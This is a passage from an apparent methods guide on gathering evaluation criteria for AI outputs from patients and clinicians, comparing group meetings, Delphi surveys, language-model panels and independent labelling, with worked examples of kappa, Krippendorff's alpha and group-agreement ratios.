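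The workshops did not test whether this kind of consultation leads to better measurements, because the researchers stopped before building an instrument from the revised definition. The participants also leaned liberal, and a more politically mixed group might have drawn the definition's boundaries differently.

### Signs that the meeting has gone wrong

Rank can affect the meeting even if everyone follows the steps. Dunham's script has the leader announce that there are no status differences in the room, but patients may not believe this if the consultant will be treating them next month. Silent writing lets them think freely, but they still have to read their ideas aloud. Possible signs of a problem are people passing once a senior person has spoken, and written ideas that never reached the flip chart, which the leader can check for by collecting the sheets. Boddy notes that the moderator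 can present the ideas so that nobody has to read out their own.

Separating people by rank also helps. Bitsch, Ferris and Lee (2009), in *Extension Teams Collecting Industry-Specific Stakeholder Input*, describe seven meetings about the problems of Michigan's dairy industry. Where they could, they put herd workers and farm owners in different subgroups so that people would speak openly. The subgroups then rejoined to clarify the list, and each person rated every item alone.

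A group can also hide a disagreement by merging ideas that only sound alike. In the worked vote, somebody might suggest combining "lists every known side effect" and "lists only the dangerous side effects" into "covers side effects properly". If everyone kept the same priorities, the new criterion would get 5, 5 and 4 points from the patients and 4, 3, 4 and 4 from the clinicians. It would rank second with 29 points, and the group's main dispute would no longer show in the results. Reporting the spread wouldn't help, because the points would hardly vary.

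Researchers make the same mistake with published criteria. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) points out that two evaluations that both report "fluency" may not measure the same thing.

Bitsch and colleagues banned merging while recording ideas and later combined items only with the participants' consent. The version of the technique on Participedia, a website about public participation, is stricter, allowing the group to reword an idea only if its author agrees and to delete one only if everybody agrees. Before merging two criteria, the leader can ask their authors to imagine a sheet that would satisfy one and fail the other. If they can, the criteria should stay separate.

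Organisers with hundreds of criteria may want to use a language model to merge them. *PReMISE* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to group rubrics that measure the same quality and, "when in doubt", to keep them apart. That is a good rule for people too. But the model has only the wording, while organisers can ask a patient what she meant by "properly".

The easiest mistake is to treat the final vote as agreement. The nurses' first vote kept the nine functions with the highest average scores and dropped the other four. But a criterion that everyone mildly wants can have the same average score as one that a minority considers essential. Bitsch and colleagues collected 722 items and reported only issues that had come up at more than two of their seven meetings. This made the list manageable, but it would have excluded a concern specific to one region. They list as a disadvantage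 that their procedure did not measure how priorities differed between groups. Cetin-Sahin, Arsenault-Lapierre and colleagues, in *Building Timely Consensus Among Diverse Stakeholders*, likewise name poor representation of different stakeholders' opinions as one of the technique's main challenges.

*Methodological reflections* advises organisers to define consensus clearly, for example as a majority vote or as the absence of significant objections. The hospital should do this before the meeting. It might decide that a criterion has general support if at least six of the seven people give it points and nobody objects. The phone number would pass if nobody objected. The full list of side effects would fail, but the organiser would keep it and record it as disputed, with the reasons on each side.

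Dunham suggests an optional second vote after the group has discussed the ideas that did best in the first. To learn about disagreements, the group should instead discuss the criteria with the widest spread of votes, and the organiser should keep both sets of votes. If the patients drop the full list in the second vote, the leader has to ask whether they heard a good reason to or noticed that they were outnumbered.

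Dunham also says the technique is meant for pooling judgements, not for decisions that involve negotiation or bargaining. The dispute over side effects may well need some bargaining.

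## Running a Delphi survey without manufacturing agreement

A Delphi survey is a series of anonymous questionnaires in which participants see the group's earlier answers in each round after the first. They don't have to meet, so the hospital could hear from 60 patients instead of three, and a patient could disagree with a consultant without the consultant knowing. But most organisers use the method to reach agreement. Some participants change their ratings after seeing how others answered, and the organiser drops any item with too little support. A disagreement may therefore disappear from the results even though nobody has settled it.

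### The steps, and where disagreement can get lost

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Khan and Prithula explain in *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI* that military planners had to make decisions about defence and future technology with very little data, and wanted experts' judgements without the social pressure of a meeting. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, and researchers have tested whether Delphi makes such estimates more accurate. But no event will show whether a discharge sheet should list every side effect, so if clinicians move towards the patients' view between rounds, nobody can say that they have moved closer to the correct answer.

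In the first round of a classic Delphi survey, people answer a broad question in their own words. The hospital could use the same question as in a meeting: "What would make this answer unacceptable to you?" Some organisers give people a text to react to instead. *Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics* collected free comments on an existing definition of AI and grouped them into five themes. This is quicker, but people may fail to raise issues that the text leaves out.

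The organiser then turns the answers into a list of items to rate, which can involve a lot of cutting. In *The core outcome set for studies on feminizing genital gender-affirming surgery*, Vallinga, Roijer and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which results of this surgery researchers should always measure. They started with 2,621 outcomes from published studies and 69 from interviews and focus groups with transgender and gender-diverse people. They cut these to 39 before the survey began, and they acknowledge that the selection was partly subjective. The hospital can reduce the risk of leaving out a criterion that matters by giving participants space to add criteria in the first rating round.

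In the rating rounds, people score each item, often from 1 (not important) to 9 (critical), and they tend to rate everything as important. In Vallinga and colleagues' first round, all 39 outcomes had a median of 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers then asked instead whether each outcome should be one of the ten that studies always measure, and 20 of the 39 met the rules for inclusion or exclusion. The hospital could likewise ask whether a criterion is among the five that matter most.

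Before each new round, the organiser shows each panellist the group's earlier answers, usually as an average beside the panellist's own rating. The organiser also sets a consensus threshold, the share of the panel that must rate an item as important before it goes into the final list. Thresholds of 70% and 75% are common, but neither is special.

### Stopping at agreement or at stability

Many organisers stop the survey when participants agree. Khan and Prithula, for example, repeat the rounds until two measures of agreement are high enough. Others fix the number of rounds in advance and drop whatever hasn't reached the agreement threshold by then.

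The alternative is to stop at stability, when people's answers have settled. Suppose that 20% of the clinicians rate a full list of side effects as critical in the first round, then 25% in the second and third, while the patients stay near 90%. The organiser can stop there and report that the two groups disagree. Waiting for agreement would mean sending out another round or giving up on the criterion.

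Counting how many individuals change their answers is better than watching the average. If three clinicians raise their rating from unimportant to critical and three others do the reverse, the percentages stay the same although six of the 20 have changed their minds. The hospital might stop once fewer than one person in ten in each group moves between "unimportant", "middling" and "critical". It should choose this threshold before the survey starts, so that nobody can stop when the results suit them.

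Murray Turoff's policy Delphi, introduced in 1970, is for questions on which informed people want different things. The organiser tries to draw out the strongest opposing positions and the arguments for each, and doesn't need a single answer at the end. Participants typically rate how desirable a proposal is separately from how feasible it is. One clinician might think a full list is feasible but undesirable because it frightens people. Another might think it is desirable but not feasible because no nurse has time to go through it. Both could rate it 3 on an ordinary importance scale. In the next round, everyone reads the arguments from each side and responds to them.

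This suits the hospital better than the classic version, but it takes more work. Someone has to write up each position fairly, and participants have to read these write-ups, not just a column of averages. The hospital could use ordinary ratings to find the few disputed criteria and use the longer exchange only for those.

### How a large group outvotes a small one

Suppose that 60 patients and 20 clinicians rate "lists every known side effect" from 1 to 9:

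| Rating | 60 patients | 20 clinicians | All 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (7–9) | 54 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 58 (72.5%) |
| Middling (4–6) | 4 (7%) | 8 (40%) | 12 (15%) |
| Unimportant (1–3) | 2 (3%) | 8 (40%) | 10 (12.5%) |

The criterion passes a 70% threshold, although 80% of the clinicians did not rate it critical. Some organisers also require that fewer than 15% of people rate an item from 1 to 3. The criterion meets that condition too, even though 40% of the clinicians rated it that low.

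The outcome depends on how many people from each group the organiser happened to recruit. If s is the patients' share of the panel, then:

pooled support = 90% × s + 20% × (1 − s)

This reaches 70% when s is five-sevenths, or about 71%. Patients make up 75% of the panel in the table, so the criterion passes. With 40 people from each group and the same opinions, support would be 55% and the criterion would fail.

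Now suppose the groups feel the opposite way about "lists only the dangerous side effects", with 18 of the 20 clinicians but only 12 of the 60 patients rating it critical. Pooled support is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. The survey's organizers would adopt the patients' criterion, drop the clinicians' and report a consensus.

The remedy is to apply the threshold to each group separately. The full list then passes among patients with 90% and fails among clinicians with 20%, and the short list does the reverse. But the hospital must still decide what to do with a criterion that passes in only one group. If it requires both groups to approve, it loses both criteria, and the rubric no longer covers how many side effects to list. If one group's approval is enough, it adopts two criteria that contradict each other. The organiser should therefore record both criteria as disputed, as after a meeting, with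 each group's figures beside them.

Separate thresholds also need enough people in each group. With 20 clinicians, 14 votes are 70% and 13 are 65%, so one person can decide the result. Treating a criterion with 13 votes very differently from one with 14 would be unwise.

Real panels can be more lopsided than the invented one. *Development and initial psychometric evaluation of a questionnaire*, which concerns recovery after intensive care, describes a panel of 20 health professionals and four former patients. The researchers pooled everyone's answers in a common formula, the content validity ratio:

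ratio = (number of people who fully support the item − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

The ratio runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when exactly half the panel supports an item. An item supported by all 20 professionals and none of the four patients would have scored 0.67, while one supported by only the four patients would have scored −0.67. The patients could comment on items and suggest new ones, but they could not have outvoted the professionals.

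*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* used the same formula with a panel of 42, who judged which criteria were necessary. It required a ratio of at least 0.429, or 30 votes, which is stricter than the formula's usual minimum for a panel of that size. A criterion could still pass if twelve panellists thought it unnecessary, and the ratio would be the same whether those twelve were spread across the panel or all came from one profession.

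### What feedback does to people's answers

The best evidence on feedback comes from medicine, where researchers use Delphi surveys to choose core outcome sets. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) describes a core outcome set as the minimum that every trial in a given area of medicine should measure and report. Without these sets, trials are hard to compare. One review of cancer trials found more than 25,000 outcomes that appeared only once or twice.

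A panel can also miss important outcomes when it leaves out the people affected. OMERACT, a group that standardises outcomes in rheumatology, held its first conference in 1992 and initially developed its outcome sets without patients. When it held a workshop on the patients' perspective in 2002, fatigue emerged as a major outcome in rheumatoid arthritis.

Omissions matter less in a core outcome set than in a rubric. Researchers can always measure something extra, but a model in training gets no reward for a quality that the rubric leaves out.

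Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, tested whether it matters whose answers people see. Their three surveys of patients and health professionals covered bowel cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. The third is closest to the hospital's problem because it asked what doctors should tell patients before an operation.

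Everyone rated the items from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly chose who would see only their own group's results and who would see both groups' results side by side. They then counted how often patients and professionals agreed on whether to keep or drop an item. Agreement was higher among people who had seen both groups' results, at 74% against 65% for bowel cancer, 94% against 82% for breast reconstruction and 78% against 65% for oesophageal cancer. The last comparison is less reliable because it covers 51 items for one set of people and 29 for the other.

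People who saw both groups' results didn't change more of their ratings than people who saw only their own group's. In most cases they changed about half, but some of the ratings ended up in different places. A short report on the oesophageal survey, Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, gives the numbers of items that passed the 70% threshold. Patients who saw only other patients' results rated 20 items as important, and those who also saw the professionals' results rated 18. For professionals, the number was 16 without the patients' results and 21 with them.

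Which results patients saw sometimes decided whether an item was kept. In the first round of the bowel cancer survey, patients rated "passing blood" 7 on average and professionals rated it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only patients' results rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' results. With a 70% threshold, the first group would have kept the item and the second would have dropped it.

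Another item suggests that the patients did not simply give in to the professionals. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, yet only 56% of the patients who saw the professionals' ratings called it essential, compared with 74% of the other patients. One group had only 42 patients and the other 44, and the researchers looked at 46 items, so chance probably explains some of the largest gaps. The overall rise in agreement is firmer evidence than any single item because it appeared in all three surveys.

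The ratings can't show why people changed them. A patient who lowers her rating may have learned something, or may have assumed that doctors know best. Brookes and colleagues mention interviews from another Delphi exercise in which people often gave the same answer for different reasons. The hospital should ask anyone who changes a rating by more than a point or two to write a sentence explaining why. The organiser learns much more from "I hadn't realised the list could put people off their tablets" than from a drop from 8 to 5.

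Brookes and colleagues recommend showing people each group's results separately because this may improve agreement. The hospital should do the same, but because a pooled average would hide the dispute from participants. But it should keep the first-round ratings as the record of what each group thought before hearing from the other. If it has time for three rounds, it could share only written reasons after the first round and add statistics after the second. Brookes and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received only reasons ended up agreeing less than people who also received statistics.

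Dropout can also make participants seem to agree more than they do. Between 11% and 26% of participants dropped out after the first round, and earlier research that Brookes and colleagues cite suggests that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. Suppose that 4 of 20 clinicians want the full list of side effects, and three of those four don't return the second questionnaire. Support among clinicians falls from 20% to 6% (1 in 17), although nobody has changed their mind. The organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who stayed and those who left.

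Feedback doesn't always bring groups together. Vallinga and colleagues surveyed people who had experience of the surgery and professionals who provided or studied it. They required at least 75% support and less than 15% opposition in both groups. After two rounds, 19 outcomes were still undecided, and on nine of these the groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. They told people where the gaps were and asked them to read quotations from both sides before rating again. They showed a ranking based on everyone's answers, but not each group's figures. After the third round, the gap was larger than ten points on ten of the 19. About half of the outcomes had moved by five points or less, so this looks much more like a stable disagreement than one still being resolved.

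Eleven people from each side discussed the remaining 17 outcomes in a three-hour online meeting. People with experience of the surgery had rated several complications lower than the professionals had, and said this was probably because they didn't know enough about them. After the discussion, they voted with the professionals to include those complications.

Participants at the meeting took a single vote on whether to exclude seven outcomes, including urinary incontinence and regret about the type of surgery. Eight of nine professionals voted to exclude them, but only six of ten people with experience of the surgery did, which was short of the threshold. The project's steering group then excluded all seven. Participants had known before the meeting that the group would decide if they reached no consensus. Vallinga and colleagues published the votes, but a researcher who uses only the final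 list of 11 outcomes will not know that the exclusions were contested.

### Surveys that set criteria for AI

Several teams have used Delphi surveys to choose criteria for AI systems in healthcare. In *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Liao, Li and colleagues drew up 34 detailed indicators for judging health chatbots. After two rounds with a panel of 16 Chinese experts, one of whom dropped out, they had 28, grouped under three headings. Experts then compared the headings and indicators in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and software converted the comparisons into weights, a technique called the analytic hierarchy process.

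| Heading | Whose concerns it was meant to cover | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and compliance | Regulators | 0.4781 |
| Health consultation capability | Health professionals | 0.4112 |
| User experience | Patients | 0.1107 |

The patients' heading has less than a quarter of the weight of the regulators' heading. Liao and colleagues suggest that the experts put safety first because health chatbots are still at an early stage. The choice of panel may also have affected the weights. Panelists needed at least five years' professional experience and either a postgraduate degree or a professional title of intermediate rank or higher. Nobody took part as a patient, so professionals decided how much the patients' concerns should count.

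The survey's figures suggest that the experts disagreed about priorities. Kendall's W measures how similarly people rank a set of items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. In the second round, it was between 0.13 and 0.17. Liao and colleagues call this a high level of agreement because it was statistically significant, but significance shows only that the rankings were more alike than expected by chance. W can also be low because people give nearly everything top marks, and in this round every indicator averaged more than 4 out of 5 for importance. The experts apparently agreed that everything on the list mattered, but not on what mattered most. Weights are supposed to show what matters most, but the published table gives one figure for each indicator without showing how far the experts differed.

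The research team also strongly influenced the result. Its rule was to keep indicators with an average rating of at least 3.5 and a limited spread, but after the first round it kept all six that failed and removed seven that passed, mostly because those seven overlapped with others or would be hard to measure. One of the seven was whether the chatbot adapts its treatment advice to the individual, which the experts had rated 4.56 out of 5 for importance. The team may have had good reasons for each decision, but a reader who sees only the final 28 indicators would assume that the panel had rejected the others. Four of the ten authors work for Bytedance Xiaohe Health, and the paper mentions Xiaohe AI Doctor as an example of the systems it has in mind. The hospital should publish a list of what it removed, who removed it and why.

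Disagreement was easier to see in a 2024 web survey that asked 20 Korean experts about language models in healthcare. Only 52 of the 84 items met the survey's criteria for validity, which included a content validity ratio of at least 0.49, or 15 votes on a panel of 20. The experts agreed on several uses and benefits but differed over the risks and over what safe use requires. The researchers reported these differences as a finding and called for more work on them. For someone writing evaluation criteria, the 32 items that failed are at least as useful as the 52 that passed. A rubric built only from the 52 would cover safety least, and safety is where people most need to know that experts differ.

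A failed item is even more useful if the organiser knows why it failed. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, asked people to justify every rating, then sorted the items by both the ratings and the reasons. An item had "strong consensus" if at least 75% of people agreed and gave similar reasons. It had "conditional consensus" if the ratings varied but the reasons pointed to the same conditions. In a survey of six experts on strength training, 60 of the 159 items had strong consensus and 94 had conditional consensus.

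The hospital could use the second class to find conditional criteria. One patient might rate the full list of side effects 9 and another 3, while both explain that patients should get the list if they ask for it. An ordinary threshold would record only that they disagreed. The method's weakness is that a single facilitator decided which reasons were compatible. Two people can also agree that "it depends on the patient" and mean different patients, so the organiser should write out the condition in full and send it back to the panel for another rating.

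### Panels made of language models

Recruiting people and keeping them for several rounds is slow, and some researchers have tried putting language models on the panel. Speed and Metwally, working at Google, gave 20 statements about treating insomnia to six senior clinicians and to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. Gemini took the same side as most of the clinicians on 19 of the 20.

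The exception was a newer type of sleeping drug. The clinicians gave it mixed ratings, mentioning the lack of long-term data and limits on prescribing, whereas Gemini endorsed it without qualification. The reasons for the other answers also differed. The clinicians drew on their own experience, on what was practical and on how treatment should change over time. Gemini used none of these and relied mainly on published evidence and general conditions. The same gap would matter to the hospital, where a ward nurse may know which line of the sheet makes people phone at night.

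Speed and Metwally also tested whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six earlier expert panels from evidence available at the time. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions in one part of the paper and 84% agreement across 32 items in another. Both figures are high, but Gemini may have seen the panels' published conclusions in training, and telling a model to ignore later evidence doesn't remove what it has learned.

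Speed and Metwally's treatment of less experienced people is a warning for anyone copying the method. In the strength-training survey, eight less experienced practitioners chose the midpoint of the scale for 38% of their ratings and often gave vague reasons. Speed and Metwally concluded that including them risked distorting the results. That may be reasonable when the goal is expert advice on training programmes, but if the hospital applied the same standard to its discharge sheet, it would exclude nearly every patient.

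Khan and Prithula ran their survey almost entirely without people. They asked three models, Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3, to rate from 5 to 10 how much protection six things deserve when governments regulate AI in education. All three gave students a 10. In the second round, after reading each other's scores and reasons, the models gave identical scores to four of the six.

The first round probably contained more disagreement than the paper reports. In the table of scores, the second model gives 9 to reliable knowledge, 8 to society, 7 to data, 6 to teaching processes and 5 to institutions. But the notes on its second-round changes list these first-round scores as 8, 9, 6, 5 and 7, which fits the order implied by its first-round reasons. Somebody seems to have copied the scores into the wrong columns. With the scores from the notes, Kendall's W for the first round falls from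 0.98 to about 0.87, and the second model ranks institutions above data and teaching processes, while the other two models put institutions last. This real difference of opinion is missing from the table, and feedback then reduced it in the second round, when the second model lowered its score for institutions to 5.5.

High agreement seems typical of panels of language models. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, a pilot study in pathology, found more agreement with every combination of model and settings than in a real panel of experts. The researchers take this as evidence that Delphi studies with language models are already feasible, but it is also a reason for an organiser looking for disagreement not to rely on them. When models do differ, the cause may be their training or the randomness in how they generate text, and neither shows how patients differ. Khan and Prithula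 acknowledge that models lack lived experience and that models' judgements carry less legitimacy in formal regulation. They recommend the method for early exploration, with human experts checking the results.

Models can still help prepare a survey for people. Khan and Prithula had their models restate the task and define its main terms before scoring anything, to check that the models interpreted it the same way. The hospital could do this with a draft questionnaire. If one model defines "every known side effect" as everything in the manufacturer's leaflet and another defines it as every effect ever reported, patients and clinicians may read it differently too. The organiser can then fix the wording before the first round, so that people who give different ratings are at least rating the same thing.

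## Having people label the same outputs independently

In independent labelling, people judge the same finished outputs without seeing one another's judgements. They don't have to put their standards into words, as they mostly do in meetings and surveys. A patient who has never thought about how long a discharge sheet should be can still say whether she would accept a three-page one. If patients and clinicians judge the same sheets, the organiser can see which ones they disagree about.

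### Setting up the exercise

The organiser learns little from sheets that are obviously good or bad, because everybody will judge them alike. The hospital needs varied, borderline sheets, including some pairs that differ in only one respect. If every long sheet also uses plainer words, nobody can tell whether patients like the length or the wording.

Models can help find borderline outputs. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, had to choose between two programs that stop controversial questions from reaching a company's chatbot. They ran both on 7,795 questions, picked 50 on which the programs disagreed, and asked people about those. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeats the text-labelling from 14 political science studies, similarly recommends using disagreement among several models to choose which texts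 people should review, because when a language model disagreed with a human coder, other human coders were often divided too.

The hospital could have a few models judge 200 sheets and choose mainly the ones the models disagree on. It should add some that the models agree on, since they may all miss something that matters to patients. People will disagree more about sheets chosen this way than about ordinary ones, so the results won't show how often they would disagree in daily use.

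Everyone then judges the same sheets alone, in a random order, without knowing who or what wrote them. Some large datasets can't be used to compare groups because their participants rated different outputs. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that each PRISM participant rated their own conversations, so no two people judged the same one.

For each sheet, people give a verdict and a one-sentence reason. Kraus and Kroll offered "yes", "maybe" and "no", so people could show they were unsure. A written reason helps people catch their own mistakes later. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators who reviewed their labels and explanations found errors on 188 of 500 items.

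Kraus and Kroll first gave everyone an example and a practice question, and they included a control question to check attention. They excluded the six of 86 people who failed it. The hospital's control question needs an answer that no careful person would dispute, such as whether a sheet with another patient's name on it is acceptable. Otherwise the hospital may exclude people for holding an unusual view.

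Finally, a few sheets should appear twice, well apart, to check whether people agree with themselves. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had people judge some of the same images again after five months. Their first and second scores correlated at 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people across the dataset. So two people with identical standards would still differ somewhat, but less than these people did.

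Consistency can also depend on the question. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts checked the same 90 descriptions of video clips for errors twice. On the Italian descriptions, their chance-corrected agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.66 for English-sounding phrases but 0.19 for missing names. If a clinician gives different answers when asked twice whether a sheet is "reassuring", her disagreement with a patient on that point means little.

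### Why verdicts reveal what people cannot describe

People often can't say accurately how they make decisions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, cite psychological research showing that explanations may be justifications people construct afterwards. They therefore inferred each annotator's rule from the labels alone. They compiled 483 concepts that might affect whether a text is safe, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones appeared in each text. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels to find which concepts led that annotator to call a text unsafe. When the annotators were language models, the fitted rules predicted their labels with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers also applied the method to human annotators.

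The hospital can do a rough version in a spreadsheet. For each sheet, the organiser records the number of pages, side effects and medical terms, then looks at what each person's rejected sheets have in common. Suppose a clinician writes "unclear" beside every sheet she rejects, but she rejects all those over one page, even the plainly worded ones, and accepts short ones full of medical terms. She seems to object to length, although she might never have said so in a meeting. To check, the organiser can show her two equally plain sheets of different lengths and ask whether length is the problem.

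Verdicts can also show that people interpret the same wording differently, as grading did for the developers who shared a criterion against hashtags. But people can only judge the outputs they see. If no sheet in the set gives a phone number, the verdicts won't show how much including one matters, and the organiser has to rely on the criteria people wrote before they saw any outputs.

### Asking for people's own views or giving them a rule

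The instructions determine what the labels mean. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. Descriptive instructions invite people to give their own view, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive instructions ask people to apply a fixed rule whether or not they agree with it, which produces consistent labels for a model that has to follow one policy. According to the paper, many projects choose neither, and end up with labels that neither record people's beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

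They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators, whom they assigned at random to three groups of 20:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a detailed guide | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

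The detailed guide made people agree, but nothing suggests that it changed what they found hateful. The people with only a short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions, although the researchers had asked them to apply criteria. They disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their personal view.

Now suppose the hospital began with a guide that said, "Accept a sheet only if it covers the dangerous side effects and fits on one page." Patients and clinicians following the guide would both reject the three-page sheet, and their labels would agree almost perfectly. Even if every patient wanted the full list of side effects, the labels wouldn't show it.

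Kraus and Kroll retell a real case in which researchers at UCLA wanted high agreement on how violent television programmes were, and wrote a coding scheme that achieved it. But the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman, and few viewers would have agreed with that.

A pilot stage can remove differences less visibly. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find ambiguities and missing rules, and revised the guidelines to address them before five people labeled each item independently. This works well if the aim is to study the disagreements that remain under a settled guide. In the hospital's pilot, however, a new rule about which side effects to mention would settle the question the exercise is meant to explore.

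The hospital should therefore start with short, descriptive instructions that still make the task clear. If patients judge whether a sheet would suit them and clinicians judge whether it would suit most patients, they are answering different questions. Asking everyone "Would you personally accept this sheet for the patient described above?" avoids this problem without telling them what to value.

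A detailed guide becomes useful once the hospital has decided what to do about the disagreements. Patients and clinicians can then use it to label a new set of sheets. Any disagreement then suggests that someone has misapplied the guide or that its wording needs work. Röttger and colleagues add that a written guide lets people see and challenge the belief it encodes.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a panel of patients and a panel of clinicians have each reached a majority verdict on 100 sheets:

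| | Clinicians accept | Clinicians reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients accept** | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| **Patients reject** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The panels agree on 60 sheets, which sounds respectable. But they would agree on many sheets even if each panel handed out its verdicts at random. Patients accept 70% of the sheets and clinicians accept 50%, so by chance both would accept 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% and both would reject 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the panels got beyond that, as a share of how far they could have got:

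kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

Kappa can also fall below 0, which means that the panels agree less often than chance would predict.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have labelled the same items. Fleiss' kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used, extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, because it works with any number of raters, with scales as well as categories, and when some people have skipped some items. It starts from disagreement:

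alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works out chance disagreement by pooling the two panels' verdicts, 120 of which were acceptances out of 200. Two verdicts drawn at random from those 200 would differ about 48.2% of the time. The panels actually differed on 40% of the sheets, so alpha is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.482, or 0.17. For two raters with no missing labels, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes the two as equivalent. They can still differ when one side accepts more than the other, as they do here.

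Researchers often attach words such as "fair" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa. James notes that the cut-offs are disputed, and recommends reporting a confidence interval as well. For the table above, a common approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.39, so kappa is still very uncertain even with 100 sheets.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose that, out of 100 sheets, both panels accept 90, patients alone accept five and clinicians alone accept the other five. They agree on 90% of the sheets, but because each panel accepts 95%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is about −0.05. The organiser should always publish the full table beside the coefficient. The table also shows the direction of disagreement, which kappa leaves out. In the original results, sheets accepted only by patients outnumbered those accepted only by clinicians three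 to one.

### Comparing agreement within and between groups

A low figure for everybody together doesn't show whether the groups disagree with each other. Suppose 10 patients and 10 clinicians judge one sheet, and half of the 20 people accept it. That could happen in very different ways:

| | Groups opposed | Both groups divided |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who accept | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Clinicians who accept | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
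| Pairs who agree, among all 20 people | 47% | 47% |
| Pairs who agree, within each group | 100% | 44% |
| Pairs who agree, between the groups | 0% | 50% |

If the groups are opposed, the hospital's dispute is between patients and clinicians. If each group is divided internally, knowing which group someone belongs to doesn't help predict their verdict, and a separate rubric for each group wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

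Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this comparison into a ratio:

group association = agreement within a group ÷ agreement between that group and everyone else

A value near 1 means group membership makes little difference. If alpha among patients is 0.60 and the equivalent figure between patients and clinicians is 0.20, the ratio is 3, so patients agree with each other much more than with clinicians. A value below 1 means patients agree more with clinicians than with other patients, and some other division may matter more. For example, patients who have taken their tablets for years might side with the clinicians, while those starting a new medicine want the full list. The ratio becomes unstable when agreement between the groups is close to zero, so it's best to report both figures behind it.

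To check that a high ratio isn't due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the group labels. The organiser would randomly reassign the labels "patient" and "clinician" among the raters, recalculate the ratio, and repeat this at least a thousand times. If only a few of the random groupings give a ratio as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Jha's study shows why both comparisons are needed. It uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two model responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so there was often no single expert view. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. With only two people in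 each group, some of the agreement within groups will have been chance.

All of this requires the organiser to keep every individual label, with a code for the person and their group. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, another well-known dataset, because its public release contained only combined scores. Individual labels also let the hospital record a soft label (the share of each group that accepted a sheet) instead of a single verdict.

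### Finding out what the disagreement is about

The hospital can't tell from a kappa of 0.20 whether its groups differ over side effects, length or tone. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between a non-expert and a professional annotation team that labelled the outcomes of 90 scientific questions. The researchers suspected that the disagreement came partly from the phrase "substantially resolved", which the instructions hadn't defined precisely. They suspected this after seeing which raters agreed most with a set of language models, since the kappa alone could equally have reflected careless labelling.

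It helps to break the agreement figure down by item and by criterion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that agreement among human raters varies widely from item to item, so an overall figure can hide a set of strongly contested outputs. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were, and alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When the same pairs came up again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. Individual annotators were therefore fairly consistent, and the low alpha for meaning seems to reflect different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

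The hospital should sort its sheets by how much the groups differ and read the reasons for the most disputed ones first. It should also read the reasons for some sheets that everyone agreed on, because people can give the same verdict for conflicting reasons.

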